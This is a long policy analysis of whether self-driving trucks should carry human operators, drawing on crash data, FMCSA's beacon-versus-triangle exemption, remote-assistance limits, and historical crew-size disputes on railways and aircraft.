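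The cars had 18 actual collisions or minor contacts, and simulations predicted another 29 if the operators had not stepped in. If all 18 were preventable, the operators' catch rate was 29 out of 47, or 62%. The rate was higher if some were not, such as when a car was hit from behind while stopped. Waymo's operators prevented nearly five contacts per million miles, about as many as in the example of the poor truck, though many of these would have been minor.

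This is the most direct evidence that supervision can work outside an experiment, but it comes from 2019, when the cars needed more help than they do now, and from test drivers whose whole job was to watch for mistakes. Waymo also ran the simulations itself and had to predict how other road users would have reacted.

Chen and Shladover (2024), whose work the paper on insurance pricing summarises, compared crash rates within San Francisco for Uber drivers, supervised automated cars and the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise. Using a single city removes differences in driving conditions, such as those between Phoenix's wide roads and San Francisco's hills, but it does not remove differences in quality between the automated systems.

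Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat to monitor each car. The cars still had crashes in the following months, but the crash reports are nearly useless for judging the monitors because they cannot show how many crashes the monitors prevented.

Insurance data on driver assistance give less support to a mandate. In 2024 IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, reported little evidence that partial automation in Nissan and BMW cars prevented more crashes than features such as emergency braking already did. Having a person supervise a system that steers was not clearly safer than having a person drive with those features. The study covered only driver assistance systems, so the result may not apply to a Level 4 truck.

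### Why supervised vehicles can look worse than they are

Companies keep people on board while a system is immature and remove them when it improves. Simply comparing crash rates with and without a person on board therefore cannot separate the person's effect from the system's quality.

In the earlier example, an operator cuts the poor truck's crashes from ten to six per million miles. The better truck, with nobody on board, crashes once per million miles. Someone who saw only the rates of six with an operator and one without could wrongly conclude that operators make trucks six times as dangerous.

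Crash records with and without a person on board are also hard to compare because they come from different roads and weather. Developers remove the person first where driving is easiest and keep test drivers on board to learn new routes and conditions. They may also put people back when something goes wrong, as Waymo did in its freeway tests. Doctors have a similar problem when they compare patients who took a drug with those who didn't, because the sickest patients are often the ones who get it.

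The opposite mistake is to give the automated system full credit for a safe record that is partly due to its safety drivers. A fleet could finish 500,000 test miles without a crash because its safety drivers caught several serious errors. The driverless half of California's test mileage is therefore better evidence about a truck with no one on board than the supervised half.

Aurora's observers are unusual in that PACCAR, according to Urmson, asked for them because of parts in the truck, not because Aurora's software was less mature than before. As the International trucks join the fleet, Aurora may run similar software with and without someone in the front seat, perhaps on the same road between Dallas and Houston. That would come closer to a fair comparison than most existing data. But the new trucks also have different sensors and computers, and data from trips with an observer who has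 no duty to intervene can't show what an operator would achieve.

### A fair comparison

To measure what an operator adds, researchers would need to compare trips with and without a person on board, using the same automated system and software version on the same routes. They should assign operators to trips at random, so that the company cannot send people along on the difficult ones. Both groups of trips would need the same mix of daytime, night and bad weather. The operator would have to be a licensed driver with a duty to watch the road, working ordinary shifts for months.

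To have an 80% chance of detecting the operator's effect in the earlier example, a study would need about 8 million miles in each group for the poor truck and 34 million for the better one, which crashed less often.

If each truck covered 100,000 miles a year, 100 trucks with operators would take almost ten months to drive 8 million miles and more than three years to drive 34 million. With 500 trucks in each group, the longer trial would take about eight months. Few companies could run a trial that size today, but Aurora's plans for 2027 would make it feasible.

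The trial would have to begin with an operator on every trip, because nobody should send out a truck as bad as the poor one with an empty cab just to measure its crash rate. Each time the operator stepped in, researchers would reconstruct what the truck would have done otherwise, as Waymo did in Phoenix. They would count both the crashes that the operator prevented and those that the operator caused or nearly caused. Some trucks would then go out without an operator only if the reconstructed error rate was low.

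The first stage could start with the safety drivers Aurora and Kodiak must already use in California. Someone other than the developer should check the reconstructions, because a company that wants to remove its drivers has an interest in finding that they made no difference.

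## Safety work other than driving

Truck drivers also inspect the truck, check the load and deal with breakdowns and crashes. Automation complacency matters much less for this work than for catching the truck's driving errors. But most of this work arises when the truck is parked, when someone else may be able to do it.

### The driver's other duties

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, wrote most of these duties for a driver in the cab. The duties to stop after a crash and help the injured come mainly from state law.

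| Duty | What the rules ask of a driver | What replaces the driver |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the truck | Check brakes, tyres, lights and other parts before leaving, and report defects afterwards | Terminal staff, then the truck's own health checks |
| Checking the load | Check it before leaving, within the first 50 miles, and then at least every 150 miles or three hours | Terminal staff, but usually nobody on the road |
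| Warning other traffic | Put out triangles or flares within ten minutes of stopping | Flashing lights on the cab |
| Fighting small fires | Carry an extinguisher | The fire service, or an automatic extinguisher if the truck has one |
| Dealing with police and crashes | Stop, show documents, help anyone who is hurt | Software that pulls over, and remote staff |
| Guarding dangerous cargo | Stay with it when the truck stops on a public road | Nothing so far |

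Inspection is the easiest duty to hand over, because a mechanic at a terminal can check brakes at least as well as a driver can. The Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of truck inspectors, has designed a stricter inspection for driverless trucks, which trained staff carry out before dispatch. The truck can then signal to police that it has passed instead of stopping at every inspection station. California still requires heavy self-driving trucks to stop at highway patrol weigh stations, according to the California DMV. Comparing the defects inspectors find there in driverless trucks with those in ordinary ones could be a good test of the new system.

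Loads are harder to check without a driver. Straps can loosen once a truck starts moving, so drivers must recheck them within the first 50 miles. The rule exempts sealed trailers that the company has told the driver not to open, so little checking is lost when a driverless truck hauls one. On a driverless flatbed, somebody would have to meet the truck on the way to check the straps, or a sensor would have to detect the slack.

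Whoever attends a truck carrying hazardous materials must be awake in the truck and out of the sleeper berth, or within 100 feet and able to see it. California bars driverless trucks from carrying these materials, so the rule does not yet affect them there. A pending federal bill would require a person on board.

### The warning-triangle dispute

A driver who stops on a divided highway must turn on the hazard lights and, within ten minutes, set out three reflective triangles about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. The driver may also use burning flares. Near a curve or the crest of a hill, the driver places a triangle as far as 500 feet back, so approaching drivers can see it before they see the truck.

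A truck with nobody on board can't do this. Reason's *House Transportation Bill Eliminates Obscure Rule That Effectively Bans Driverless Trucks* calls the rule "a de facto ban". The rule did work rather like an operator mandate, although FMCSA had not written it as one.

In 2023 Aurora and Waymo, which had also been developing self-driving trucks, asked for a five-year exemption that would let any company with Level 4 trucks use flashing amber lights, mounted high on the cab, in place of warning triangles. Of the 51 public comments on the request, 25 were in favour, 25 raised concerns and one was neutral. *Driverless trucks are coming and unions aren't happy about it*, an article from Understanding AI, describes a contest between business interests and labour groups, which is mostly right. But the National Fraternal Order of Police and the Institute for Safer Trucking also supported the request,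 while the Truck Safety Coalition, another safety group, had concerns.

The two companies each submitted one study, and FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for an Exemption* (2024) describes both in some detail.

Waymo paid the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute to test 48 drivers on a closed track, half by day and half at night. The drivers passed a stopped truck, marked with either beacons or triangles, in three places: on the shoulder, in their own lane, and on the shoulder after a curve. Participants tended to say they preferred the beacons. But at the curve in daylight, 9 of 12 drivers detected and recognised the truck with beacons, compared with 12 of 12 for the truck with triangles.

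Aurora parked a truck beside Interstate 45 in Texas and used its sensors to record how more than 7,000 passing vehicles reacted. It tested beacons and then triangles for eight minutes each, by day and at night, on a straight road, on left and right curves, and beyond the crest of a hill. Slightly more motorists responded to the beacons overall, but slightly more responded to the triangles in five of the eight combinations of road and lighting.

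FMCSA refused the exemption in December 2024. It found the design of the beacons too vague because the companies wanted to allow "any configuration of similar effectiveness". It also found too little evidence to justify an exemption for every driverless truck in the country. Aurora had tested the beacons for only about 64 minutes. In both studies, people switched on the beacons, so neither showed that an automated truck would do it promptly.

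FMCSA probably made too much of the curve result. If the two devices worked equally well, all three misses would still have occurred with the beacons about one time in nine. A more serious flaw was that neither study included a stopped truck with no warning device. If motorists move over because they see the truck on the shoulder, beacons and triangles will get similar results even if one of them is useless.

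FMCSA also pointed out that the beacons are farther from approaching traffic than the triangles are. A truck and trailer are about 70 feet long, so a light on the cab is roughly 270 feet beyond the farthest triangle, a distance a car covers in just under three seconds at 65 miles per hour. On a straight road at night, a bright light may be visible from far enough away to make up the difference, but a bend may hide it until the driver is almost at the truck.

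Aurora started driverless service the following April anyway. It told the truckers' magazine Land Line that it had "established effective processes for deploying warning devices" (*Aurora deployment prompts questions about warning device regulation*, 2025). Around the same time, Wolf, a lawyer who works with the industry, told the Department of Transportation in an email that developers "cannot scale the service without an exemption". Both statements could be true, since a company with a few trucks on one route can arrange for someone to put out warning triangles, but doing so for thousands of trucks would be much harder.

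The companies had meanwhile challenged the refusal in court. In October 2025, under a new administration, they reached a settlement that gave Aurora a limited waiver. The waiver lasted three months, and FMCSA (2025) agreed to reissue it unless Aurora broke the conditions or a safety problem arose. The lawsuit ended on 24 October, according to Land Line. Reason reported that the waiver covered only Aurora, but other companies could use it by notifying FMCSA, and Kodiak did.

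Aurora then applied for a five-year exemption. FMCSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Application for Exemption* (2026) summarises Aurora's findings from the first three months of the waiver. Its 34 trucks had driven more than 500,000 miles, many of them with people on board, and had used the beacons for nearly ten hours. Aurora reported no faults and no collisions while the trucks were stopped with the lights on.

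That is decent evidence that the lights switch on and stay on, but almost no evidence about crashes. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier for miles, ten hours without a crash rules out only rates higher than about one crash for every three hours and twenty minutes that a truck is stopped, and trucks with even a very bad warning light would probably crash less often than that.

Land Line's *Hundreds of truckers speak out against driverless truck exemption* (2026) reports that the independent truckers' association, OOIDA, and hundreds of individual drivers opposed the application. One common objection was that warning triangles need no electricity. The owner of a small fleet, quoted by CDLLife, called them "a fail-safe" that stays visible even if a truck loses all power. A backup power supply deals with ordinary faults, but not with a crash that destroys the front of the cab or tips the truck on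 its side.

FMCSA's exemption runs from 7 October 2026 to 7 October 2031. Cruz (2026) sets out the conditions in *U.S. Approves Beacons Instead of Triangles for Certain Level 4 Autonomous Trucks*. The lights must flash to the front and rear from specified points on the cab, meet a brightness standard and have redundant power. They must come on as soon as possible, and within five minutes. Companies must report to FMCSA every year, and within five days of certain crashes in which the beacons were on or should have been. Other companies can use the exemption if they notify FMCSA and show they meet the conditions.

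These conditions address the complaints about vague design and power failures but do much less about the weak evidence. Aurora's application relied on the same two studies from 2022, and the ten hours of beacon use couldn't show how motorists react on a sharp bend. FMCSA decided that the studies, test data and new controls together were enough to expect at least the same level of safety.

Using flashing beacons instead of warning triangles seems reasonable on a straight highway. Beacons can start flashing at once, while a driver may take ten minutes to put out triangles and has to walk beside moving traffic. Wind can also knock triangles over. The case for beacons is weakest on bends and hilltops, and a better study would compare beacons, triangles and no device there. A light at the back of the trailer might also help. FMCSA has sought comments on a separate request to use LED message signs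 instead of triangles, and the company that made the request would mount one above the rear doors.

The House bill that covers dangerous cargo would also write the beacons into law and forbid FMCSA from disallowing them later. That would give companies certainty, but it would be strange to do this just as the first annual reports begin to arrive.

The exemption also weakens the argument that a truck needs an operator to put out warning triangles. Aurora asked that it cover Level 4 trucks even with a human driver on board, so an operator might not have to put them out.

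### What remote staff can do

Remote staff can advise a driverless truck, and when it stops, they can also talk to the police and arrange a tow. A short delay in the connection is harmless if the truck is parked. But remote staff can't tighten a strap or put out a fire.

California requires companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds, but an officer who gets an answer right away may still wait an hour for someone to arrive. The California DMV therefore also requires companies to give first responders access to a manual override and to update their emergency plans every year. Local emergency officials can close an area to automated vehicles, and companies must direct theirs to leave within two minutes of the message, though a truck with a dead engine can't move.

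There is little public information on how many trucks one remote worker covers, but the number affects how long a stopped truck waits for help. As a rough example, suppose ten workers are always on duty for 200 trucks, and each truck needs ten minutes of help a day. That is about 33 hours of work spread over 240 hours of staff time, so somebody will nearly always be free. If an ice storm stops 50 of the trucks at once, however, each worker has five to deal with, and the last one waits 40 minutes. Waymo's robotaxis had this problem on a larger scale during the San Francisco power cut. A company could bring in extra staff before a forecast storm, but not before a sudden failure.

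The House bill would require remote assistants for heavy trucks to hold a commercial licence and work in the United States, according to *The BUILD America 250 Act*, a summary by the law firm Sidley. A licensed trucker may give better advice about a shifting load than someone who has only driven a car, but neither requirement would shorten the queue of trucks waiting for help.

### When minutes matter

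A company can send a roadside crew to do physical tasks. Aurora's route between Dallas and Houston is roughly 200 miles long. If crews waited only at the two ends and drove at 60 miles per hour, they would take more than an hour and a half to reach a truck that broke down halfway. To reach any truck within half an hour, the company would need about four crews along the route. To reach it within ten minutes, the time a driver has to put out warning triangles, the company would need ten. Crews would have to be on duty whenever the trucks ran, but the same crews could serve 20 trucks or several hundred.

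Half an hour is soon enough for a burst tyre or a loose strap if the truck has already parked somewhere safe. A few emergencies can't wait that long:

- **Fire.** An overheated brake can set a tyre alight, and the flames can spread to the trailer. A driver might put out a very small fire, or unhook the trailer to save the tractor. But someone has to notice the smoke first, so inattention matters here after all, and a heat sensor might detect the problem sooner.
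- **Injuries.** Remote staff can call an ambulance at once. A person at the scene can also press on a wound or see that someone is trapped under the truck. Passing motorists may do the same, though perhaps not at three in the morning, and the operator may be hurt too.
- **A truck or its cargo blocking a lane.** Just past a bend, or if the beacons have failed, a person with triangles or a flare could prevent a second crash. An operator might also be able to drive the truck out of the way.

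These are good reasons to want someone there, but they rarely come up. At the 2020 rate of one injury crash every three million miles, an operator costing $1.08 a mile would cost about $3 million per injury crash. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at a little over $13 million in its cost-benefit studies. To justify the cost through help after injury crashes alone, operators would have to save a life in about one of every four or five, and most injury crashes are far too minor to put anyone's life at risk.

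## Earlier crew requirements on trains and aircraft

The same dispute arose over trains and aircraft long before it reached trucking. As new equipment took over part of a crew member's work, companies wanted to eliminate the position, and unions argued that it was needed for safety. Crews shrank in several of these cases, so there is some record of what happened afterward.

### Arkansas's six-man crews

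Full-crew laws set a minimum number of people for a train. American states passed most of them in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, and Arkansas had the strictest. Its 1907 law required an engineer, a fireman, a conductor and three brakemen on freight trains of more than 25 cars, on railroads with more than 50 miles of line. A 1913 law required six people for moving cars in cities. The trial court in *Missouri Pac. R. v. Norwood* explained that steam trains needed most of this crew anyway, so the early dispute was about the third brakeman and his counterpart in the rail yard.

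The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the laws in 1911, 1916 and 1931. After the 1931 ruling, the Court let the railroad amend its complaint and present evidence of how much trains had improved. The trial court accepted that trains had changed a great deal, but not enough to make the laws unconstitutional, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1933.

By the 1960s diesel locomotives had replaced steam, and the railroads sued again. They called the six-man crew featherbedding, which means making an employer keep workers it does not need. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Arkansas agreed in *Chicago, Rock Island and Pacific Railroad Co. v. Hardin* (1967). Freight trains in other states ran safely with five people or fewer. Arkansas itself exempted 17 short railroads, which used crews of two to six and seemed to have no safety problems as a result.

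The state and the unions also argued that Arkansas could keep the laws as economic legislation even if they no longer made trains safer. The judges refused to consider this argument because earlier courts had treated the laws as "safety measures and nothing else". Supporters had defended the laws on safety grounds for 60 years and could not easily switch to defending them as job protection.

In 1968 the Supreme Court reversed the decision and upheld the laws again. Railroad workers had described accidents that a fireman's lookout helped to avoid, but the statistics were inconclusive. The Court thought that elected legislators should decide how much to pay for safety, and it did not itself find that six people made a train safer than five. Arkansas voters had also refused to repeal the laws in 1958.

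The exemption for short railroads resembles AB 33's uneven treatment of parcels and passengers. The railroads argued that if a train needed the extra men, it needed them regardless of who owned the track. The Court replied that trains on at least one short line went no faster than 35 miles per hour, while those on longer lines could reach 65 or 75. Small railroads might also find the wages harder to afford. Only the difference in speed concerns danger, so cost partly shaped even a law that courts accepted as a pure safety measure.

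The railroads also complained that Arkansas set no minimum crew for their competitors, including cargo trucks. The Court said that a legislature could deal with the dangers of one industry without investigating all the others.

### Firemen on diesel locomotives

A steam locomotive's fireman tended the fire that powered it. Diesels have no such fire, and Kemp notes in *Railroad Work Rules and New Technology* that the job might have ended when they replaced steam. But a national agreement in 1937 kept firemen on diesels. Their union later claimed, partly on safety grounds, that some diesels needed an additional fireman, according to the report of Emergency Board No. 70, one of the panels that presidents appoint to investigate rail disputes.

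Firemen had other work by then, which included watching the track, passing signals, making small repairs on the move and taking over if the engineer collapsed. In 1959 the railroads proposed to drop them from freight and yard service, and in 1962 a presidential commission largely agreed. To prevent a national strike, Congress sent the dispute to binding arbitration in 1963, which it had never done before.

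The arbitrators considered whether firemen did useful work separately from whether safety required them, two questions that the charge of featherbedding combines. They found no evidence that firemen were "being paid to do nothing", and called that accusation irresponsible. But they found that most freight trains could run safely without a fireman, because a brakeman usually rode in the cab too and could keep a lookout.

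An arbitration award let railroads remove firemen from 90% of diesel freight and yard crews. The union chose which 10% kept them, based on safety or workload. The arbitrators thought a fireman was clearly necessary on yard engines without a working dead-man control, a device that stops the engine if the engineer becomes incapacitated. Arkansas's full-crew laws still applied because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1966 that Congress had not meant to override them.

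By 1970 the railroads had eliminated 18,000 firemen's jobs and saved more than $1 billion, according to Emergency Board No. 177 (1970).

Accidents of various kinds increased from 1964 to 1966, while casualties fell. Both trends had begun before the award, so neither shows how much the firemen had contributed to safety. The district court concluded that the cuts had no substantial effect on safety, except that fewer employees were exposed to injury.

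That exception also matters for trucks. The earlier formula comparing trucks with and without an operator counts only crashes, so it leaves out the danger to the operator. Removing the operator would save some lives even if trucks crashed just as often.

In 1970 the union presented Emergency Board No. 177 with statistical models that linked the rise in accidents to the loss of firemen. The railroads disputed the link, and the board did not find the new evidence convincing enough to depart from the conclusion of all earlier panels that freight diesels rarely needed a fireman. The union had been able to keep firemen on the runs it considered most dangerous, so comparing trains with and without firemen would have been as misleading as comparing supervised and driverless trucks.

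Although the board rejected the safety argument, it recommended protecting the firemen. Railroads would hire no more of them, but those already in the job could stay until they retired or left. A new job would combine the work of firemen and brakemen, and the railroads would train people for promotion. In return, the union would stop opposing the repeal of full-crew laws. The board left the two sides to work out how to share the savings.

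This rule came close to protecting jobs openly, and it would stop applying once the last fireman retired. An equivalent rule for trucks would protect today's drivers without requiring companies to hire an operator for every new truck.

The 1962 commission had also wanted to revise train crew sizes as conditions changed, up to once a year. Emergency Board No. 172 recorded that the unions objected to giving a tribunal the final say over a matter they had a legal right to negotiate.

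### Two people on a freight train

American train crews shrank from about five people in the 1960s to two in the 1990s, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration* (2026). The two are usually an engineer, who drives, and a conductor, who keeps track of the cars, talks to dispatchers and deals with breakdowns. Some smaller railroads use only an engineer.

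One-person crews drew little attention from regulators until July 2013, when a runaway train carrying crude oil derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. The explosions and fires killed 47 people. The train's only crew member had parked it on a slope for the night without setting enough hand brakes, and it rolled away after the air brakes lost pressure.

Supporters of larger crews thought a second person could have helped with the job or checked it. But Canadian investigators said they could not conclude that the use of a one-person crew contributed to the accident. The Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates rail safety in the United States, wrote in 2019 that the connection was "tangential at best" and blamed the engineer's failure to follow the rules.

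A second crew member at Lac-Mégantic might have insisted on more hand brakes, or might have accepted too few. Either way, the accident is weak evidence about the value of having a person watch a machine, because no one was aboard when the train began to move. A second person could have helped with the physical work of securing the parked train.

The FRA reversed its position on crew size twice. In 2016 it proposed requiring two people on most trains, while admitting that it had no "reliable or conclusive statistical data" on whether one-person crews were less safe. In 2019, under a new president, it dropped the proposal because it still had no such data, and tried to stop states from setting their own minimums. A federal appeals court threw out that decision in 2021, partly because it found that the lack of data did not justify overriding the states. The FRA proposed the requirement again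 under the next president and issued the final rule in April 2024.

*Train Crew Size Safety Requirements* (2024) generally requires two crew members on a train but lets railroads apply for exceptions. The largest railroads must show that a one-person train would be "as safe or safer" than a train with two. They must submit a risk assessment, the public gets 60 days to comment, and the FRA normally decides within 120 days of receiving the application. Railroads that win approval must report on safety every year. Smaller railroads can often notify the FRA instead of applying if they meet conditions such as fitting an alerter, which stops the train if the engineer does not respond.

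Railroads have a clearer way to get an exemption than AB 316 or AB 2286 gave truck companies. A railroad knows what it has to prove, and a regulator can approve one operation without changing the rule for everyone. But with so little data on one-person crews, it could be hard to prove that they are as safe as larger ones.

The FRA said it did not have enough data to put a money value on the rule's benefits, but it pointed to accidents caused by human error, which rose from 0.95 per million train miles in 2013 to 1.34 in 2022. Vantuono's *FRA Crew Size Rule* notes that labour agreements prevented the largest railroads, which run most of those miles, from using one-person crews. Most of the increase therefore happened on trains that already had two people. The increase may be a reason to be careful about cutting crews, but it is not evidence that the second person prevents accidents.

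The FRA had a better case when it described what conductors do. A former engineer testified that when the horn and bell failed to warn a small child on the track, the conductor ran out onto the nose of the locomotive and saved the child. Others described conductors who helped clear blocked crossings, including one that was holding up an ambulance. After an oil train hit a derailed grain train in Casselton, North Dakota, in December 2013, crew members helped keep the fire from spreading. These stories show that a second person can save lives, but not how often, or how many of the same emergencies a lone engineer with outside help could have handled.

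The FRA also counted the possible benefit of stopping railroads from switching to one-person crews without counting what they would have saved by switching. It estimated that the rule would cost $6.6 million over ten years, leaving out the wages of second crew members because the large railroads already employed them. Its 2016 estimate, of up to $27.7 million, had included some labour costs. If the railroads would have kept two-person crews anyway, the rule costs little but also prevents few accidents. If they would have switched, the rule might prevent accidents, but the extra wages are part of its cost.

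Railroads challenged the rule, and on 11 August 2026 the Eleventh Circuit upheld it two to one. The majority held that a safety regulator does not need statistical proof and should not have to wait until enough one-person trains have crashed to provide it. It added that the railroads had not produced evidence that crew size makes no difference. Judge Elizabeth Branch dissented, objecting that the FRA had not identified a single accident caused by using one person instead of two, had ignored labour costs and had not explained why it changed its position. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the majority gave those costs little weight, partly because the FRA might approve one-person crews in some cases.

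The decision leaves the rule in force, but the judges were deciding whether the FRA had acted lawfully, which is much easier to show than that a conductor prevents accidents.

The National Taxpayers Union's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1* complained that the FRA had issued the rule "under the guise of safety". The engineers' union, BLET, praised the Trump administration for defending it in court. *New Railroad Safety Enhancement Act Builds Momentum*, from another rail union, SMART-TD, argues that Congress should pass a law because a later administration could reverse a rule.

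In May 2026 a House committee voted 54-11 to add a rail safety measure, including a two-person crew requirement, to a large transport bill. President Trump had endorsed the measure while seeking union support for Republicans in the midterm elections, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump-Backed Rail Safety Bid Cleared by GOP-Led House Panel* (2026). FreightWaves reported that railroads said the measure would cost them billions and raise consumer prices.

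The same bill would make it easier to run trucks with nobody on board, by writing the exemption from warning triangles into law. Congress could therefore require two people on a train that has its own track and none on an 80,000-pound truck that shares the road with cars. One possible reason for the difference is that a train can carry far more dangerous cargo. But the railroads' 1968 complaint about cargo trucks would be harder to dismiss this time, because one legislature would set both rules in the same bill.

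### From three people in the cockpit to two

Early jet airliners usually carried a flight engineer, who sat behind the two pilots and managed the fuel, electrical and other systems from a separate panel. By the late 1970s manufacturers could automate much of this work and move the remaining controls within the pilots' reach. Some smaller jets already flew with two people in the cockpit. The Boeing 737 had two at some airlines and three at others, partly because of union agreements.

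When the Federal Aviation Administration approved a new version of the DC-9 for two pilots in 1980, the Air Line Pilots Association objected and threatened a national stoppage. President Reagan appointed a three-member task force in 1981, led by John McLucas, a former head of the agency. It concluded that two pilots could fly the aircraft safely and that safety did not justify a third crew member. It reached a similar conclusion about the larger jets then in development, including the Boeing 757 and 767. The union had agreed to accept the findings, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared as airlines retired their older aircraft.

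The task force had better evidence than the railway panels because airlines had been flying jets with two pilots for years. The accident record showed no sign that a third person made flying safer. The comparison was imperfect because two-person and three-person crews flew different aircraft on different routes. Airline accident rates continued to fall as flight engineers left the cockpit, but better engines, warning systems and training could have hidden a small loss of safety.

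Manufacturers have since proposed that, on long flights, one of the two pilots fly alone at cruising altitude while the other rests on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of the idea, led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. It found in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could adequately show that this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The agency considered flights with only one pilot on board an even more distant prospect.

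Most of the study's reasons concern problems affecting the pilot at the controls. A pilot flying alone might fall asleep or become ill without anyone noticing, and nobody would be there to catch the pilot's mistakes. Going to the toilet would leave the controls unattended. The resting pilot could return in an emergency, but people who have just woken up are often slow and confused.

That last problem would be much worse in a truck. Airline pilots at cruising altitude often have minutes to work out what is wrong, while an operator asleep in a truck's berth might have three seconds.

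### Who had to prove the case

| Crew member | Who had to make the case | Evidence on crew size | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas's extra crewmen | Railroads, to overturn the laws | Conflicting testimony and accident totals | Lookout, signals, switching |
| Diesel fireman, in 1970 | The union, to restore the jobs | Accident totals before and after the cuts | Lookout, repairs, relieving the engineer |
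| Train conductor | Railroads, to use one person | Very little on one-person crews | Managing the train, hand brakes, emergencies |
| Flight engineer | Manufacturers, then the union that objected | Years of flights with two and three people | Running the aircraft's systems |
| Second pilot while cruising | Manufacturers, to use one pilot | Risk assessment, but no airline record | Cross-checking and sharing the flying |

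When the evidence was poor, the side that had to prove its case usually lost. The railroads could not show that Arkansas's extra men were useless, and the firemen's union could not show that removing them had caused accidents. Neither result is strong evidence of how many accidents the men prevented. Aguiar-Curry's demand that truck companies prove their safety first could therefore decide the outcome for years, regardless of how much an operator improves safety.

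Accident totals varied too much from year to year to reveal a modest effect from smaller crews. The human-error accident rate on American railways, for example, rose by 13.6% between 2021 and 2022 with no comparable change in crews. Ordinary variation could have hidden a 10% rise in accidents caused by removing a crew member. Past crew reductions are therefore good evidence against predictions of disaster, but weak evidence that the removed crew members had never prevented an accident.

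A crew position was easier to defend when it involved active work that no machine or colleague could take over. A conductor can set hand brakes, and a second pilot shares the flying and checks the other's decisions. The flight engineer also had active work, but designers automated much of it. The fireman's role as a lookout was harder to defend because someone else in the cab was already watching. A truck operator would also mostly watch, but would be the only person in the truck doing so.

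The 1963 arbitrators separated the question of safety from the question of jobs, but only by taking the fireman's duties one at a time and asking who else could do them. The pilots' union agreed in advance to accept a finding that might go against it, which makes it easier to believe that safety was a real concern for the union, even though it also had jobs to protect.

### Where the comparison with trucks breaks down

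All the earlier crew cuts left at least one person at the controls, but taking the operator out of a truck leaves no one. The success of cuts from three people to two, or five to two, therefore cannot show that going from one to none is safe. Evidence for that has to come from the automated system's own record.

Removing the last person also removes some of the dangers. One of the FRA's main reasons for a second crew member was that a lone engineer might collapse, and the European study raised the same concern about a lone pilot. A driverless truck has no driver who could fall ill, and it can pull over, unlike an airliner over the Atlantic. However, a human operator in a self-driving truck has to judge whether the software has misread the road, a task that steam-age brakemen did not have.

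The costs are very different too. The longest freight trains stretch for nearly three miles and can carry as much as several hundred trucks, so the conductor's wage adds little to the price of moving each ton. A truck operator's wage is spread over a single load. A second crew member on a train could therefore pass a cost-benefit test while preventing far fewer accidents per ton-mile of freight than a truck operator would need to prevent.

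Truck regulators could at least collect better data than the railways did. In 2016 the NTSB recommended that the FRA's accident form record how many people were in the controlling cab, because the form recorded only how many were on the train. A crash report for an automated truck could state who was on board, where they sat, whether they had a duty to watch the road, and when they first touched the controls. The truck's own cameras and computers could supply most of this information.

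## How mixed motives shape a requirement and the trust placed in it

The motives behind an operator requirement matter partly because better crash data can improve the requirement only if the people who control it are willing to change it. A good motive does not prevent crashes by itself, but the sponsors' aims can determine what the operator has to do, whether anyone measures the results, and when the requirement ends.

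Someone who cared only about safety would want a camera that detects when an operator stops watching the road, and a supervisor to review the footage. But a person who cared only about jobs might see the camera as a way to get operators fired. If the two have to agree on a bill, the easiest compromise is to leave the camera out, and operators will probably catch fewer errors as a result.

The aims don't always conflict. Shorter spells of watching would keep operators more alert and also employ more of them.

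### A mandate for safety and a mandate for jobs

A mandate written only for safety would cover every automated vehicle that posed a similar danger, whatever it carried. The operator would sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and have no other work while the truck was moving. The law would also limit how long an operator could watch without a break. Companies would have to run staged-error tests like those described earlier and publish the share of errors operators caught and how often they intervened when the truck was driving correctly. A company whose operators caught too few errors would have to change their shifts or training, or find a safeguard that worked better.

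The mandate would also need an end point. Suppose a truck could run without an operator after a million supervised miles with no more than one dangerous error, counting errors that the operator corrected. The better truck in the earlier example, which averages one such error per million miles, would pass about 74% of the time. The poor truck, which averages ten, would pass about once in 2,000 attempts.

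A truck that made three errors would pass 20% of the time. An operator who caught a third of those errors and caused one crash would not change that truck's overall safety, so letting it run without one would do little harm. But companies could not be allowed to keep retaking the test, because such a truck would have nearly an even chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The law could allow another attempt only after the company had fixed the errors, and could require an operator again if a software update made the truck worse.

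A mandate written only to protect jobs would require one employee per truck, at a set wage, and give displaced drivers first claim on the work. It would apply wherever automation threatened the most jobs, regardless of the vehicle's weight. Operators could do paperwork or sleep, as long as they were paid for every hour. A good safety record would not end the requirement, since a truck that no longer needs a person is the main threat to the job. A milder version might end when the last of today's drivers retired, as the 1970 emergency board recommended for railway firemen.

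| | Safety only | Jobs only | AB 316 and AB 2286 | AB 33 | DMV rules of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles covered | Any that pose a similar danger | Those that threaten the most jobs | Those above about 10,000 pounds | Delivery vehicles of any size | All, with more test miles for heavy ones |
| Operator's duty | Watch the road and be ready to act | Be on the payroll | Be present, trained and licensed | Be present, trained and licensed | Watch the road and be ready to act |
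| Measure of success | Catch rate and crashes caused | Number of jobs and pay | Review of safety and employment | Review of safety and employment | Crash and malfunction reports, safety case |
| Pay and hiring | No rules | Wage floor, displaced drivers first | No rules | No rules | No rules |
| What ends it | A set error rate | Nothing, or the last driver's retirement | A vote after the review | A vote after the review | Test miles and a DMV permit |

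The three bills took only parts of each model, so they could have led to badly paid operators who prevented few crashes, which would have served neither job protection nor safety well.

The DMV's rules are much closer to the safety mandate. Their main weakness is that they set no maximum error rate for the test miles.

### Self-interest behind safety laws

Supporters of the California bills could reply that few safety laws would pass if all their backers needed pure motives. Campaigning for a law takes money and years of work, and people who stand to gain from it are more likely to provide them.

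American insurers, for example, campaigned for airbags in the 1970s, expecting to save money on claims. When the federal government dropped a rule that would have made carmakers fit airbags or automatic seat belts, the insurer State Farm fought the decision up to the Supreme Court and won in 1983. NHTSA later estimated that front airbags had saved about 50,000 lives in the United States by 2017.

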